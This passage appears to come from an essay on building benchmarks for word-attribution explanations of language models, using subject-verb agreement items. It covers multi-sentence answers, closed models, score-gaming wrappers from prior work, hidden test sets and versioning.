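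Items like this catch methods that always choose the subject, but their results should be reported separately. Most models make few mistakes, so combining items with correct and wrong predictions would hide a method's failure on the wrong ones. Labels for wrong predictions also depend more on edits, because English grammar doesn't determine why a model made an error. This favors methods that edit the text, as does any label based on measured effects. Items with a difference close to zero are best left out, because a harmless edit could reverse the difference.

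### Longer answers

People usually want to explain answers longer than a single verb. Most methods do this by scoring the prompt separately for each generated token and adding up the results. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* argues that this ignores the influence the prompt has through words the model generated earlier.

Suppose a model responds to a two-sentence prompt with two sentences. Its first sentence depends 80 per cent on prompt sentence 1 and 20 per cent on prompt sentence 2. Its second sentence, which states the answer, depends 90 per cent on its first sentence and 10 per cent directly on prompt sentence 2. Counting only direct influence from the prompt would give prompt sentence 2 all the credit for the answer. Including influence through the model's first sentence gives prompt sentence 1 a share of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent and prompt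 sentence 2 the other 28 per cent.

The paper's method, CAGE, does this for the whole response. It first sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a word such as "cabinets" counts against the answer.

To test CAGE against known answers, the researchers used school mathematics problems and inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the real sentences. A real sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share among the real sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, one erasure method's coverage rose from 0.237 to 0.420 on the smaller Llama model. The highest average coverage for any method was 0.635.

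A baseline that gives every sentence the same score might have beaten every method tested. In the paper's example, the distractors fill every even position, so there are never more distractors than real sentences. If the other problems follow this pattern, the baseline would get perfect coverage. With three real sentences and two distractors, for example, each sentence would get 0.2 of the total, and any share from 0.17 to 0.5 passes the test. CAGE's higher coverage may therefore come partly from spreading the attribution more evenly. The distractors should also look like real sentences from a mathematics problem, since a method could learn to ignore the words "Unrelated sentence".

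A builder can keep a word-level label for a longer answer by comparing two continuations that differ in one place, such as "is in the drawer" and "are in the drawer". The target is the difference between their total log-probabilities. If the verb contributes 3.0 to this difference and the other words only 0.2, the label for the verb still applies.

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the builder must also decide whether to keep that reasoning when editing the prompt. Suppose the model writes that the subject is "key" and that "key" is singular, and the builder then changes "key" to "keys" in the prompt. If the builder keeps the written reasoning, the answer may stay the same because the model can take it from the reasoning. If the model writes its reasoning again, the answer will probably change. The two methods measure different effects, so each item should record which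 one was used.

### Sampled answers and closed models

Chatbots usually choose their words at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The contrast between "is" and "are" avoids this problem because the model computes both logits before it samples a word. For longer answers, Shilpika and colleagues ran each prompt 500 times and kept the most frequent response fixed while they computed the scores. This works for short answers, but 500 runs of a long one could produce 500 different texts. A benchmark should store the exact response it explains and how often the model gave it.

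Many commercial models don't let users compute gradients, which rules out most of the methods in the agreement benchmark. Erasure, LIME and SHAP still work if the service returns probabilities. Users can also compute the item's target, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, as long as the service hasn't adjusted the probabilities.

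If the service returns only text, the builder can ask the model to choose between "is" and "are" many times and count the answers. This is enough to detect large effects. With 200 answers per version, the subject's effect of 7.5 would have a standard error of about 0.8. The attractor's effect of 1.0 would have a standard error of about 0.6, which is too large to establish that the attractor has any effect. The builder would need about 700 answers per version to reduce that standard error to a third of the effect.

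Poerner and colleagues tested a version of LIMSSE that needs only the predicted class but, as they note, ignores the strength of the evidence. In the worked item, this version could find "key" but might miss the attractor, because the model predicts "is" whether the attractor is singular or plural. Closed models can also change without notice, so a builder could rerun a few fixed items before each test and start a new set of results if their values have changed.

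### Methods tuned to the score

Once a benchmark has a leaderboard, people will choose whatever raises their score. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far this can go with the ERASER deletion tests. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the words an explanation had selected, or was missing those words. They then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier:

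1. If the text is complete, return the classifier's usual answer.
2. If it contains only the selected words, return the original label with a probability of 1.
3. If the selected words are missing, return the original label with a probability of 0.

On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations and the classifier's F1 score did not change. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it. On two of the five datasets, the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified a complete text as an altered one.

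The trick works because texts with missing words are easy to recognise and the person submitting the explanation also controls the model. A benchmark of controlled perturbations can remove both conditions by using ordinary sentences and running every method on models the organisers choose.

Another of Hsia and colleagues' tricks, which games a test called EVAL-X, is harder to prevent. In EVAL-X, a separate model, trained on texts with random words masked, predicts the label from the selected words. Hsia and colleagues selected the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten words per review, the separate model was right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original classifier on full reviews. The selection used the classifier's prediction but no other information about the classifier.

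The same trick would work on agreement items. A program could check which verb the model preferred and give the highest score to a noun that matches the verb in number. It would choose "key" when the model preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinets", and "cabinets" when the model wrongly preferred "are". It would therefore pass the test even when the model's prediction was wrong. "The key to the cabinet" would reveal the trick, because both nouns are singular and the program would have to guess.

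A program that also parsed the sentence could still find the subject. To detect such a program, the organisers could fine-tune a copy of a small model to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. After "The key to the cabinet", both models would prefer "is", but the original would base this on "key" and the copy on "cabinet". A method that never examines the model would give the same explanation for both, so it would fail on one of them. The organisers would first have to confirm with edits that the copy had learned the new rule.

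Hsia and colleagues argue that a metric is a useful benchmark only if raising the score also brings about the improvement people want. No set of agreement sentences could meet this standard alone, because someone could build a method that works well only on agreement. This is another reason to publish separate results for each phenomenon.

### Hidden items and new versions

"The key to the cabinets" would be a poor choice for a real benchmark. Linguists have used the phrase as an example for decades, so it probably appears many times in language models' training data, often followed by a discussion of the correct verb. Wikipedia sentences have a similar problem because developers commonly train models on Wikipedia.

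Editing the subject can reveal memorised sentences, since a model repeating a phrase may keep the same verb. It is safer to write new sentences and compare the results with those for public sentences of the same structure. If a model is much more confident on the public ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

Publishing the labels can inflate scores. Integrated gradients can't memorize the labels, but its users can try 20 baselines and report the one that scores best. A method with trained parameters can learn the labels directly, and a chatbot asked to name the important words may have been trained on them. The benchmark should therefore have a public set for choosing settings and a hidden set for the published results.

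Existing shared tests offer a partial model for this. *MIB* assigns a fixed counterfactual to every prompt in its training, validation and test sets, so that all methods face the same comparison. In the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants to the circuit track uploaded circuits or scores for the parts of a model, and the organisers evaluated them. Entrants can do this without seeing the test prompts, because a model has the same parts whatever the prompt. Word scores apply to only one text, so entrants to a word-attribution benchmark would have to submit code for the organisers to run. The organisers should not send hidden items to commercial models, because the companies may store them, but they could test those models on retired items.

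A hidden set loses its value if people can test methods on it without limit. If someone submits 100 equally good versions of a method, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the best version will score about 5 points too high by luck. A limit of a few submissions per year would reduce this, and the organisers could publish the old hidden set each year and replace it with new templates.

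Each release needs a version number that covers the sentences, labels, models and tokenizers. Correcting labels can change scores greatly, as it did for ALTI-Logit in the agreement test, so results from different versions shouldn't be ranked together. After a correction, the organisers should rerun every method and keep the old results available.

Researchers should also report how many items passed the checks for each model and phenomenon. If editing the subject changes the preferred verb in 95 per cent of the agreement items for one model but only 60 per cent for another, the two models' average scores are based on different sets of sentences. A method could then score higher on the second model only because the harder items were dropped.
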